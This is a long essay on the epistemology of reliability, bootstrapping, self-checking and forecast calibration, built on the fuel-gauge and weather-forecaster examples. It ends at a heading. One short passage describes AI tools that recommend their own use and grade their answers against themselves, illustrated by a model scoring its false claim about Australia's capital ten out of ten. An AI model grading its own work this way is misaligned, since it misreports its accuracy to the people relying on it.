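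Goldman had made a related point about wishful thinking. Suppose that, unknown to us, a benevolent demon is about to start making our wishes come true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable in the long run, but we would still call the beliefs it produces unjustified. Goldman suggested that we would do so because we believe wishful thinking is unreliable, in which case this judgement too depends on what the person making it believes about reliability.

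Brandom's account has the awkward result that two people can disagree about whether Norman knows something because they have different information about him, even if they agree on everything else. It also makes BonJour's example harder to explain. BonJour tells his readers that Norman is completely reliable, so they are in the same position as the archaeologist's colleagues. If they still don't want to say he knows, they must be judging how he manages his own beliefs, or else not really believing in his power.

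### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa avoids choosing between these judgements by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, he describes an infant or higher animal that responds to nearby food much as a thermometer responds to heat, but is complex enough to have beliefs. It has no wider view that would explain what it senses or how. Sosa says it can have animal knowledge, which requires only a true belief from an ability that mostly gives true beliefs in the relevant surroundings. Reflective knowledge also requires the belief to fit into the person's view of the world and of her own abilities.

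By these definitions, Norman can have animal knowledge that the President is in New York, but not reflective knowledge, because nothing in his view of himself explains how he could know this. The chick sexer in the story does better because she knows that she has a reliable ability, even though she can't explain it.

Sosa lets both sides use the word "knowledge", but he also has a reason for thinking that reflective knowledge is better. An adult who knows something about food and how people perceive it is usually more reliable about what is edible than an infant who just responds to it. For example, the adult can suspect that a perfect apple in a shop window is made of wax.

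Sosa also shows that believing in one's own reliability means little by itself. He imagines a person whose beliefs are chosen at random by demons. By coincidence, the beliefs are perfectly coherent and include a detailed account of the person's own abilities and why they are reliable. But none of the beliefs match his experience. He believes he has a splitting headache when he has none, and that he is looking at a piece of black coal when it looks to him like a white snowball. Nobody should rely on him, even though he can explain in detail why he thinks he is reliable.

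### Does reflection make people more accurate?

In *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that understanding one's own mind is useful in practice. Mice can see, but they don't know that they have a visual cortex, so they can't correct for optical illusions. A person who knows that two equal lines can look unequal can measure them with a ruler. Yudkowsky once asked a man in an online chatroom why he expected no nuclear war for a hundred years, and the man eventually answered, "Pure hope." Hoping for peace is very weak evidence that there will be peace, so anyone who notices that hope is affecting a prediction can adjust it.

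Mice may not be as limited as this suggests, since a confidence signal can help an animal avoid mistakes without understanding how its mind works. People also correct some errors without understanding them. Someone who puts on glasses that shift everything to one side will miss when she reaches for a cup, but after a few minutes of practice she will reach accurately, even if she knows no optics. She has to miss first, though, while someone who understands the glasses can allow for the shift in advance.

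Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that reflecting often doesn't make people more accurate. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar 2024) sets out the evidence. In a well-known experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost. When the experimenters asked why, they talked about the knit, the weave and the workmanship.

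People who reflect on their beliefs tend to remember the evidence for them and look harder for faults in the evidence against them. Kornblith concludes that much reflection is little more than "self-congratulation". It often leaves people's beliefs unchanged, and can make people more certain without making them more accurate. If he is right, someone's belief in her own reliability may grow while her reliability stays the same.

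Ambardekar replies that people can improve their beliefs without finding out why they hold them. He imagines a detective who suspects the butler without knowing the real cause of his suspicion. If the detective goes through the evidence again, he may discover that the butler's employer planted some of it. The example shows that reflection can work in such cases, but not that it often does. Ambardekar's main reply is that Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone, and that people reflect better with others.

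In an experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, people gave arguments for their answers to some reasoning problems. The researchers later showed them their own arguments as if they were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid. They must have been able to see the faults all along, but had looked less carefully when they thought of the arguments as theirs.

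Groups also do well on puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. In another puzzle from the same test, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Most people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes. Ambardekar cites a report that 83% of people working alone get at least one of three such questions wrong and about a third get all three wrong, while groups of three or more get none wrong.

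The figure for groups looks too good. If a third of people miss all three questions, then about one in 27 randomly chosen groups of three would start with no correct answers. For every group to succeed, those groups would have to work out all the answers through discussion. This is possible, and Ambardekar cites other studies in which groups reached answers that no member had at the start, but it would be surprising if discussion never failed.

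These puzzles also suit groups unusually well, because people can recognise the right answer once someone explains it. In arguments about politics or religion, people who hear opposing views sometimes become more convinced of their own. Ambardekar suggests that discussion works better when group members think in different ways and disagree moderately. He claims that people reflect better together than alone in several respects, but not that they are reliable overall when they do.

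Other people can also give Norman information that he could not get by reflection. A friend could telephone New York whenever Norman announced that the President was there. If Norman were right fifty times in a row, and his future announcements were like the ones already checked, the friend could be 95% confident that he would be wrong no more than about 6% of the time.

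## The driver who tests a fuel gauge by reading it

Norman's friend can check Norman's clairvoyance by telephoning New York. Norman could also try to check it alone, by consulting it about where the President is and then about whether he was right. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, which means concluding that a source is reliable from a record of successes confirmed only by that source.

Jonathan Vogel published the standard example in 2000. Roxanne finds out how much fuel is in her car by reading the gauge. The gauge works, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out how she reasons on a day when it reads "F":

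1. The gauge reads "F".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge matches the tank on this occasion.

She reasons the same way when the gauge reads half or a quarter. After many days she notes that it has matched the tank every time, and concludes that it is reliable.

Now suppose the needle had stuck at "full":

| Day | Fuel in the tank | Gauge | Roxanne's result | Result with a dipstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
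| 1 | Full | Full | Match | Match |
| 2 | Three quarters | Full | Match | No match |
| 3 | Half | Full | Match | No match |
| 4 | A quarter | Full | Match | No match |

The stuck gauge also gets a perfect score, because Roxanne compares the needle only with her belief about the fuel, which she got from the needle.

A real driver would become suspicious if the needle hadn't moved in 300 miles, but only because she knows that driving uses fuel, which she didn't learn from the gauge. Titelbaum removes this clue by having Roxanne's brother drive the car or partly fill it each day, so she doesn't know what reading to expect. Even a needle that moved at random would then pass her test.

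### Why each step looks permitted

By the reliabilist standard, Roxanne is justified in believing that the gauge reads "F", because her eyes are reliable. The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she can infer that the gauge is right this time. After enough such readings, she can generalise to a justified belief that the gauge is reliable, although she started without that belief and only looked at the dashboard.

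Reliabilists apparently have to say that Roxanne has established that her gauge is reliable. They don't have to say the same about the driver with the stuck gauge, because an unreliable process produced that driver's beliefs about the tank. Yet Roxanne took no more care than the other driver and could not have told their situations apart.

Goldman also requires a believer to make proper use of evidence against her belief, but this doesn't solve the problem, because Roxanne has no such evidence. The problem also arises without the generalisation. Titelbaum supposes that she knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so a single reading is enough for her to conclude that it is always right.

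In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Cohen (2010) argues that the problem affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before we have grounds for thinking it reliable. On one such theory, if a card looks red to you, that alone justifies believing it is red, unless you have reason to distrust your eyes. Cohen imagines testing his colour vision by having someone hold up cards. The first looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his vision worked. After doing the same with the others, he decides that his colour vision is reliable. A man to whom red things looked green could get the same result. Cohen admits that the test might have revealed some faults, for example if a card had seemed to change colour as he watched, but he thinks this is far too little to show that his vision is reliable.

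### Requiring grounds for trust first

Perhaps Roxanne should not have trusted the gauge in the first place. Barnett holds that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. On this view, she goes wrong as soon as she believes the tank is full.

This rule is plausible for a gauge, but it can't apply to every source. Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* describes someone who may trust a thermometer only after checking it against a second, which she must first check against a third, and so on. She could read the manufacturer's test reports instead, but then she would need grounds for trusting those.

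Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers how to check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You can look for yourself, ask another person to look or set up a camera, but all of these checks rely on perception, since even with a camera someone has to look at the photograph. Alston suspects that every good argument for the reliability of the senses takes some of its premises from the senses, and that the same is true of memory and reasoning.

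Sosa stops the regress by holding that we may trust our senses by default but need a reason to trust a gauge. Crispin Wright similarly thinks that we are entitled to accept that perception is reliable without evidence. Both views fit how people behave, since a driver may wonder about her gauge but seldom about her eyes. Melchior objects that it is hard to say why the senses should be trusted by default when instruments are not, unless it is because the senses are more reliable, which is what we wanted to find out.

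Cohen has a different answer. Before you look at a card, you can ask what you should believe if it looks red. If looking red is a good reason to believe that a card is red, you should believe that it is red. You can do the same for every other colour, so you already have some reason to think that the card's real colour will match the way it looks. When you do look, you learn only which colour it is. This explains well why the test feels empty, since you finish it with the same trust in your colour vision that you started with.

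But Cohen's answer implies that we have some reason to believe our eyes are reliable before we have used them, even though they could have been unreliable. Cohen admits that this seems like pulling a rabbit out of a hat. It is also doubtful whether supposing that a card looks red can support the same conclusion as seeing one that does.

### Tests that cannot fail

Vogel would let Roxanne record her matches but not generalise from them, because he thinks nobody can use a method to justify the belief that the same method is reliable. Cohen objects with a story in which an oracle tells him that his colour vision is reliable if it works a certain number of times in a row. Once he has counted that many successes, the conclusion follows by logic, without any generalising. If Vogel's ban still applies, Cohen can know two things without being able to know what obviously follows from them. If the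 ban covers only generalisations, it doesn't stop him from reaching the absurd conclusion. Cohen is right that the problem starts before Roxanne generalises. Her first mistaken "match" in the table comes on the second day, when she is still only recording.

One could block the driver's reasoning here by saying that she knows the tank is full and knows the gauge reads "full", but doesn't know that they match. Melchior argues that we have to accept something like this if we reject both bootstrapping and the demand for prior grounds. This is hard to believe, since she only has to put the two facts together to see that they match.

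Titelbaum instead asks what makes the procedure objectionable. He calls an investigation of some claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

- At the start, the investigator is not justified in believing the claim.
- She knows that the investigation will not justify her in rejecting it.
- She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

He argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss. In his example, the King of England has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it isn't. The stories turn out to be true, but the King knew beforehand that he would hear convincing stories either way, so hearing them should not make him any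 surer of the rumour.

A test can be certain to succeed without being no-lose. If there is oil just under your feet, drilling there will find it, but as far as you know the hole may be dry. Vogel doubted that a procedure is defective just because it can give only one answer, since checking whether you are conscious can only give the answer "yes". Titelbaum replies that this check doesn't meet his first condition, because you couldn't have considered the question beforehand without already being justified in believing the answer.

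Probability theory supports Titelbaum's complaint. Suppose the tank is equally likely to be at any of four levels each day, and there is a 50% chance that the gauge works and a 50% chance that its needle moves at random among the four marks. Roxanne's method will give five matches in five days whether or not the gauge works, so the chance that it works stays at 50%. If she uses a dipstick instead, a working gauge will still match five times, but a random one has only a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of doing so. After five matches, the chance that the gauge works is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

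A useful test must be more likely to fail if the source has the fault we are worried about. It isn't enough that the test could fail. Roxanne might decide to reject the gauge if its needle fell off. Her test could then fail, but it would still miss a stuck needle.

### Accepting some circular support

Some philosophers accept that bootstrapping can provide support. Peter Markie, in *Easy Knowledge* (2005), counts beliefs from an unchecked source as evidence that the source is reliable. He accepts that this evidence is of limited value, because using it to answer someone who questions the source would beg the question. Michael Bergmann thinks that bootstrapping is faulty when the person doubts the source or ought to, and harmless otherwise.

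Cohen replies that his colour-card test shouldn't convince even him, whether or not anyone else has challenged him. The calculation about the gauge supports him, since Roxanne's matches don't change the chances at all. She might be entitled to trust her gauge without testing it, but she shouldn't then count her readings as a test.

Markie and Bergmann have a stronger case if they mean only that some checks must rely on the source they are checking. Frank Ramsey pointed out that we can examine the reliability of memory only by using memory. For example, a man who tries to recall ten telephone numbers and then looks them up has to remember his guesses while he turns the pages. But he may still find that he got seven of them wrong, because he compares each guess with the number in the directory.

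### Judging induction by its past success

The common defense of induction, that it has worked so well, itself relies on induction, as Hume pointed out. In *The Problem of Induction*, Salmon compares this to a crystal gazer who looks into his ball to find out whether crystal gazing works, and sees that it will succeed in the future while science will have a run of bad luck.

The philosopher Max Black tried to show that an argument of this kind need not be circular. Its premise is that induction has usually succeeded under a wide variety of conditions, and its conclusion is that induction will probably succeed next time. The conclusion isn't among the premises, and Lewis Carroll's dialogue shows we needn't add the rule as a premise either. Salmon accepts this but calls the argument "rule-circular" because it uses the rule it is supposed to support.

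The record of induction is better evidence than Roxanne's record of her gauge, because we checked our predictions against what happened and could have found them wrong. The doubtful step is from past successes to the next case. Salmon shows this with a counter-inductive rule, under which we should expect the next case to differ from most past ones. This rule has usually failed, so by its own standard it will probably succeed next time.

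A chicken that followed such a rule would become surer with every feeding that no more food was coming. After 1,000 feedings it might put the chance of food at 1 in 1,002, where Laplace's rule gives 1,001 in 1,002. It would be wrong almost every day until the farmer came to kill it, and if it could reflect on its record, it would take those failures as evidence that its rule would succeed next time. The rule could also have failed its own test, because a long run of successes would have led the chicken to expect a failure. So each rule passes its own test on a real record, and could have failed it, but the two make opposite predictions.

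Black would exclude the counter-inductive rule because we have independent reasons to reject it. He argued that someone who already has some trust in induction can learn from its record that it is better or worse than she thought, but he didn't claim that this answers Hume. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* defends a similar position, that we may use a way of reasoning until we have a specific reason to doubt it. We have a good reason to reject counter-induction, because it has so often led to false conclusions, but that reason wouldn't persuade anyone who already reasoned counter-inductively.

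Yudkowsky accepts this in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He imagines asking such beings why they keep using a method that never works, and they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" He also points out that the same evidence can support opposite predictions. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. Laplace's rule gives a 4/11 chance that the next ball is red. But if the urn started with ten balls of each colour and nobody puts any back, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red.

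Yudkowsky's defence is that we have to examine our reasoning with the reasoning we have, because we have nothing else to use. If we think induction is our best method, we would be foolish to set it aside when asking how well it works. He denies that this justifies every circular argument. Suppose a sheet of paper contains the claims that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Those claims would be the same whatever helium weighed, because nothing connects the paper to helium's weight. Natural selection, by contrast, can explain how our brains came to be roughly accurate.

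This is a good reason for someone who already uses induction to keep using it and try to improve it. But it is a poor answer to a complete sceptic, and Russell admitted the same of his own argument from survival. In *My Kind of Reflection* (2008), Yudkowsky admits that he has not worked out the exact difference between his kind of loop and circular logic. He also warns against treating consistency as a sign of truth, because an imaginary map and four copies of it will agree just as well as five accurate maps of a city.

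Gerhard Schurz has tried to avoid the circle with mathematical results about choosing between prediction methods by their past success. He argues that such a strategy is optimal and that its optimality justifies ordinary induction. Henderson (2023) examines the second step and finds no convincing argument for it.

### What makes a check independent

Titelbaum notes that philosophers often say Roxanne needs an independent check, but rarely say what would make it independent. Judging by the dipstick example, the check must determine whether the gauge was right without relying on the gauge, and whatever makes the gauge go wrong must not make the check go wrong in the same way.

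Suppose the car also has a low-fuel light that depends on the same float in the tank as the gauge. If the float sticks near the top, the gauge will read "full" and the light will stay off even when the tank is empty. Two devices that are each wrong on one day in ten for unrelated reasons will both be wrong on only one day in a hundred. But if a shared float causes all their errors, they will both be wrong on one day in ten, and Roxanne will learn nothing from their agreement.

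Whether a check is independent also depends on what is in doubt. Roxanne reads the dipstick and the gauge with the same eyes, so the dipstick is an independent check on the gauge but not on her eyesight. She could have an optician test her eyes, but nobody can test all human perception without using some of it.

An animal can benefit from an independent check without knowing it has had one. When the chicken runs to the farmer and finds the trough empty, its expectation of food weakens. This check is independent because the chicken's expectation has no effect on whether the trough has food.

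A system that grades its answers against those same answers gets no such correction. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that people may go on trusting AI tools for reasoning because the tools recommend their own use. Developers could also build a powerful tool that is subtly wrong and be unable to tell, if nobody has the right answers to compare with. If a language model says ten times that Sydney is the capital of Australia and counts each repetition as a success, it will give itself ten out of ten. Someone will have to correct it using an outside source, such as an atlas, that shows Canberra as the capital.

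## The forecaster who is calibrated whatever happens

Roxanne learned nothing about her fuel gauge because she compared it only with itself. A weather forecaster has a better check, because she can compare her forecasts with the weather. She is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she says 30%, and likewise for her other forecasts. But a forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the weather, so being calibrated doesn't show that she knows anything about it. A forecaster can also be certain that he is calibrated when he is badly wrong.

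### An opponent who controls the weather

Suppose an opponent hears the forecast each morning, then makes it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise. It always rains when the forecaster says 40% and never rains when she says 60%. Every forecast she uses will be at least 50 percentage points from the actual frequency of rain on the days she gives it. Real weather isn't chosen to defeat the forecaster, but a method that worked against every such opponent would need no assumptions about the weather.

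Now suppose the opponent knows her method but has to settle the day's weather before she tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%. He can no longer send rain when she says 49% and sunshine when she says 51%, because he doesn't know which she will say. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who may choose at random can, in the long run, bring her forecasts as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

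### A method that needs only a record of past errors

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a method simple enough to carry out with pencil and paper. The forecaster limits herself to a few forecasts, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. For each one she keeps a running gap, which is the number of rainy days on which she used that forecast minus the number there should have been. Suppose that after 47 days her record looks like this:

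| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days | Rainy days there should have been | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 25% | 12 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 75% | 8 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If any forecast has a gap of zero, she uses it. Otherwise she looks for two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. There is always such a pair, because the gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive, so the sign must change somewhere in between. Here it changes between 25% and 50%. She picks one of the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller gap. Since the gap at 25% is twice as large as the gap at 50%, she says 25% with a chance of one in three and 50% with a chance of two in three. The next four days might go as follows:

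| Day | Gap at 25% | Gap at 50% | Chance of saying 25% | Chance of saying 50% | She says | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | +2 | −1 | 33% | 67% | 50% | Rain |
| 49 | +2 | −0.5 | 20% | 80% | 50% | Rain |
| 50 | +2 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | Dry |
| 51 | +2 | −0.5 | 20% | 80% | 25% | Dry |

On day 48, rain would have made her record worse if she had said 25% and better if she had said 50%. A dry day would have done the opposite. She sets the chances of giving each forecast so that the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel, whatever the weather. They cancel more exactly when the two forecasts are closer together. Foster and Hart prove that if she uses the average gap per day in place of the total, her expected error in the long run is at most half the distance between neighbouring forecasts. This limit is 12.5 percentage points with her five forecasts, and half a point if she can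 forecast any whole percentage.

The forecaster may need a very long time to become well calibrated. According to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026), the total error under Foster and Vohra's original guarantee can grow as the two-thirds power of the number of days. Halving the guaranteed average error therefore takes eight times as many days. Mathematicians are still working out how far they can improve on this.

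She can do much better if her audience accepts a narrow range, such as "25% to 35%", and judges her by whichever end is closer to what happened. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) shows that she then doesn't need to choose at random. With ranges ten points wide, her average error after 1,000 days would be at most six points.

The method doesn't refer to clouds or air pressure. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting", because it only guarantees that the past record will tend to improve. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) similarly describes a family of methods that predict by correcting past mistakes. A computer could run such a method with no belief about tomorrow's weather or its own calibration. It would store and use its past errors, but so does a chicken that learns by Pearce and Hall's rule. Someone who had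 read the proof could be confident of the program's calibration before it made any forecasts, and still not know whether it would rain the next day.

The guarantee fails if the outcome can depend on the forecast she has drawn. This can happen when the forecast is about people. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail may cause its customers to withdraw their money. Foster and Hart have a method for such cases that doesn't use random choice. It achieves a weaker kind of calibration, which pools the records of forecasts that are nearly the same.

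### Certain of one's own calibration

In 1982, Dawid proved that a forecaster must give a probability of one to being calibrated in the long run if his probabilities are coherent and he learns each day's weather before he forecasts the next day's. Coherent probabilities obey the laws of probability. If his didn't, someone could offer him a set of bets that he considered fair but that were bound to lose him money overall.

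Suppose that every evening the forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day is equally likely to exceed or not. To him, each day is then like the toss of a fair coin, whatever happened on earlier days, because he took those days into account when he chose the temperature. He must therefore be certain that, in the long run, half the days will be warmer than the temperatures he named. If 80 of the first 100 are warmer, an onlooker will conclude that he guesses too low, but he must still attribute the result to luck, even though his own probabilities gave it a chance of less than one in a billion.

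The same argument covers forecasts of rain. It also covers any infinite selection of days, such as the days after a wet day, as long as the forecaster can tell beforehand whether a day belongs to it.

Dawid points out that it would be incoherent for the forecaster to correct his forecasts to match his record. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days when he said 30%, so he decides to say 20% the next time he is inclined to say 30%. He already knew his record when he arrived at 30%, so he would be giving the same event two different probabilities on the same evidence.

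The theorem assumes that he learns the outcomes as he goes along. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a coherent person who gets no feedback need not expect to be calibrated. For example, someone who answers a hundred quiz questions before seeing any solutions can coherently suspect that she has been overconfident throughout, unless she regards the questions as independent.

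Dawid was troubled by his own result. Forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, and he thought no realistic forecaster would be so sure of his own calibration. That certainty would be harmless if some coherent set of probabilities were calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, but he doubted that such a set existed.

Oakes (1985) settled the question in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. He imagined weather in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 points higher. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance of rain is 100% minus the forecast. It rains on about 80% of the days when the forecaster says 30%, and on about 30% of the days when he says 70%. Every forecast he keeps using is miscalibrated, although the forecaster initially gave this miscalibration a probability of zero. He can't avoid it by choosing between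 neighbouring forecasts at random, as Foster and Vohra's forecaster does, because he has to state the probability he actually holds.

### Is the certainty arrogant?

The philosopher Gordon Belot made a broader complaint about Bayesians, who hold that rational people have coherent probabilities and update them on evidence. Some theorems imply that such people must be certain, before they see any evidence, that their opinions will converge on the truth, even on problems that no method seems likely to get right. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that these theorems count against the Bayesian account of rationality because they show that it requires a kind of arrogance.

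Joseph Kadane had already defended the Bayesian view in a comment published with Dawid's paper. He saw coherence as a very mild requirement. A man who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, though he will probably be wrong within days. Kadane also pointed out that Dawid's forecaster must have decided in advance how he would respond to every possible observation and every new theory of the weather, which no human being could do. If he had done it, a run of bad forecasts would give him no reason to change his plan, and no finite run, however bad, contradicts a claim about what happens in the limit.

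Another reply, in *Bayesian humility* (2016), is that Belot's argument works only against Bayesians who accept countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive things will happen is the sum of their separate probabilities. The rule excludes a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, because each ticket would need a probability of zero, and the zeros would not add up to one. A Bayesian who drops the rule can be as humble as she likes about whether she will reach the truth. Dawid's proof also used the rule, but he believed his general conclusion would hold without it.

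In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object to the standard they take Belot to use in deciding which failures are too common to ignore. It is a topological standard for judging whether a set of sequences is large or small. By that standard, in almost all sequences of wet and dry days, the proportion of wet days keeps swinging between nearly none and nearly all. Someone who used the standard as a guide to what to expect would have to be almost certain of such weather, and so would not be modest. Cisewski and colleagues would call scientists modest if new facts can change their opinions and so settle their disputes.

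These replies make the certainty look less troubling, but they also show that it can't help anyone decide which forecaster to believe. Kadane's man with his odd-numbered days must be exactly as sure of his long-run calibration as a coherent meteorologist with forty years' experience, because their certainty comes from coherence alone.

Dawid himself advised treating one's probabilities like a computer system for diagnosing patients, which doctors use while it seems to work and change or discard when its predictions clearly fail. He accepted that this would be incoherent and that nobody could guarantee it would improve forecasts.

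### Calibrated and useless

Calibrated forecasts can be useless, like those of the forecaster who said 30% every morning. The same is true of someone who always says 50% in a place where it rains every other day. Statisticians can measure what is missing with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). A lower score is better. It is the sum of two parts:

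- The calibration score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster used it.
- The refinement score measures how mixed the weather was on days with the same forecast. It is zero if those days were all wet or all dry.

Three forecasters of the alternating weather would score as follows:

| Forecast before wet days | Forecast before dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
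|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is miscalibrated, but anyone who kept notes for two weeks would see that it rains when the forecast is 75%. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that expertise lies in sorting the days, and that someone with no expertise can correct the numbers. Whenever the expert says 75%, an assistant looks up how often it has rained on earlier days with that forecast and announces that figure instead. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the expert's calibration score, even if the weather is chosen to make the assistant fail. This method can't improve the constant forecast of 50%, because that forecast doesn't separate wet days from dry ones.

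Calibration is still useful. A traveller who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 70% can follow that rule in any city with calibrated forecasts, without studying the local forecaster's habits. More generally, Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that people who treat calibrated forecasts as true probabilities will have no regrets in the long run, whatever their goals, in the sense that no other fixed way of responding to the same forecasts would have served them better. A farmer who hears a calibrated forecast of 50% every day has nothing to gain by treating it as 40% or 60%, though he would gain a great deal from a forecaster who could tell rainy days from dry ones.

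A dishonest expert can mislead people and still be calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) explains that a calibrated forecaster has to get the average right but can say less than she knows. Suppose it rains on half of all days, an umbrella seller knows exactly which ones, and people buy an umbrella for the day whenever she gives at least a 50% chance of rain. If she tells them what she knows, she makes sales only on the wet days. If she says 50% every morning, she makes sales every day and is still perfectly calibrated.

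### Can a test expose an ignorant forecaster?

The umbrella seller would fail a stricter test that used only the days after a wet day. It never rained on those days, although she forecast a 50% chance of rain. The rule of succession, which gave the chicken a 99.9% chance of food, fails in the same way. In alternating weather its forecasts settle at 50%, because they depend on the number of wet days but not on their order.

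But other patterns need other checks. If the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry ones, half of the odd-numbered days are wet and so are half of the even-numbered ones, so checking them separately won't reveal the pattern. We would have to look at the days that follow two wet days in a row. Foster and Vohra (2011) report in *Calibration*, a survey of the field, that adding such checks doesn't solve the problem, because some randomising method will, in the long run, satisfy all the checks that a computer could carry out.

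*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example of how to cheat a test. Suppose a tester checks only whether the average forecast is close to the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather says 50% on the first day. After that, she says 100% if her forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0% if they add up to more. The two totals then always differ by exactly a half, so after 100 days her average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain.

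This test is weak, but Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that better ones have the same flaw. His proof covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days, provided that someone who knew the true probabilities would have, say, a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities were. For each such test, there is a way of choosing forecasts at random that gives a completely ignorant person at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather does.

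The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the weather. If the opponent announced the probabilities he was using, the forecaster could repeat them and pass, since the test rarely fails anyone who states the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, which applies to games of this kind, then implies that she has a randomised strategy that does equally well without the announcement. She needs to know the test to find this strategy, but if the tester keeps it secret, she can instead prepare for a mixture of the tests he might use.

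Researchers have since found ways round the result, each of which gives up one of its assumptions. A tester can demand a complete theory at the start, stating the forecasts the expert would make after every possible sequence of weather. The tester can then use predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after", even if tomorrow turns out dry. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that tests limited to the actual weather and the forecasts actually made can't expose an ignorant expert who knows the test. Tests of complete theories can, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed one in *A nonmanipulable test*. Foster and Vohra warn that an ignorant expert may survive such tests for an extremely long time.

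It also helps if the tester already knows something about the weather. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, assume that the order of wet and dry days does not affect the probability of a sequence. With this assumption, a tester can expose a false expert from day-to-day forecasts alone. This is a strong assumption, and it would be wrong wherever wet days tend to come together.

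Cheating may also take too much computation. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a quick test in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. An ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing only if she can factor such numbers herself, which is much harder than checking the factors.

The most practical remedy is to compare forecasters. A Brier score of 0.25 doesn't by itself show that a forecaster is ignorant, since nobody can do better in the long run if the weather is like a fair coin toss. But if a rival scores zero on the same days, we know that she missed something. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. In the alternating weather, it rained on every day when the umbrella seller said 50% and her rival said 100%. This test works if one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities.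 Olszewski and Sandroni found that if neither does, both can still pass comparisons of this kind with invented forecasts, however the weather turns out.

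## The network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

A forecaster who passes a calibration test may know nothing about the weather. A network that accurately predicts where a planet will be next month must have learned something about orbits, but its accuracy alone doesn't show what. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He could predict where the planets would be without being able to explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet:

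*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*².

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, this law also covers tides and falling apples.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would arrive at Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

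### The inductive bias probe

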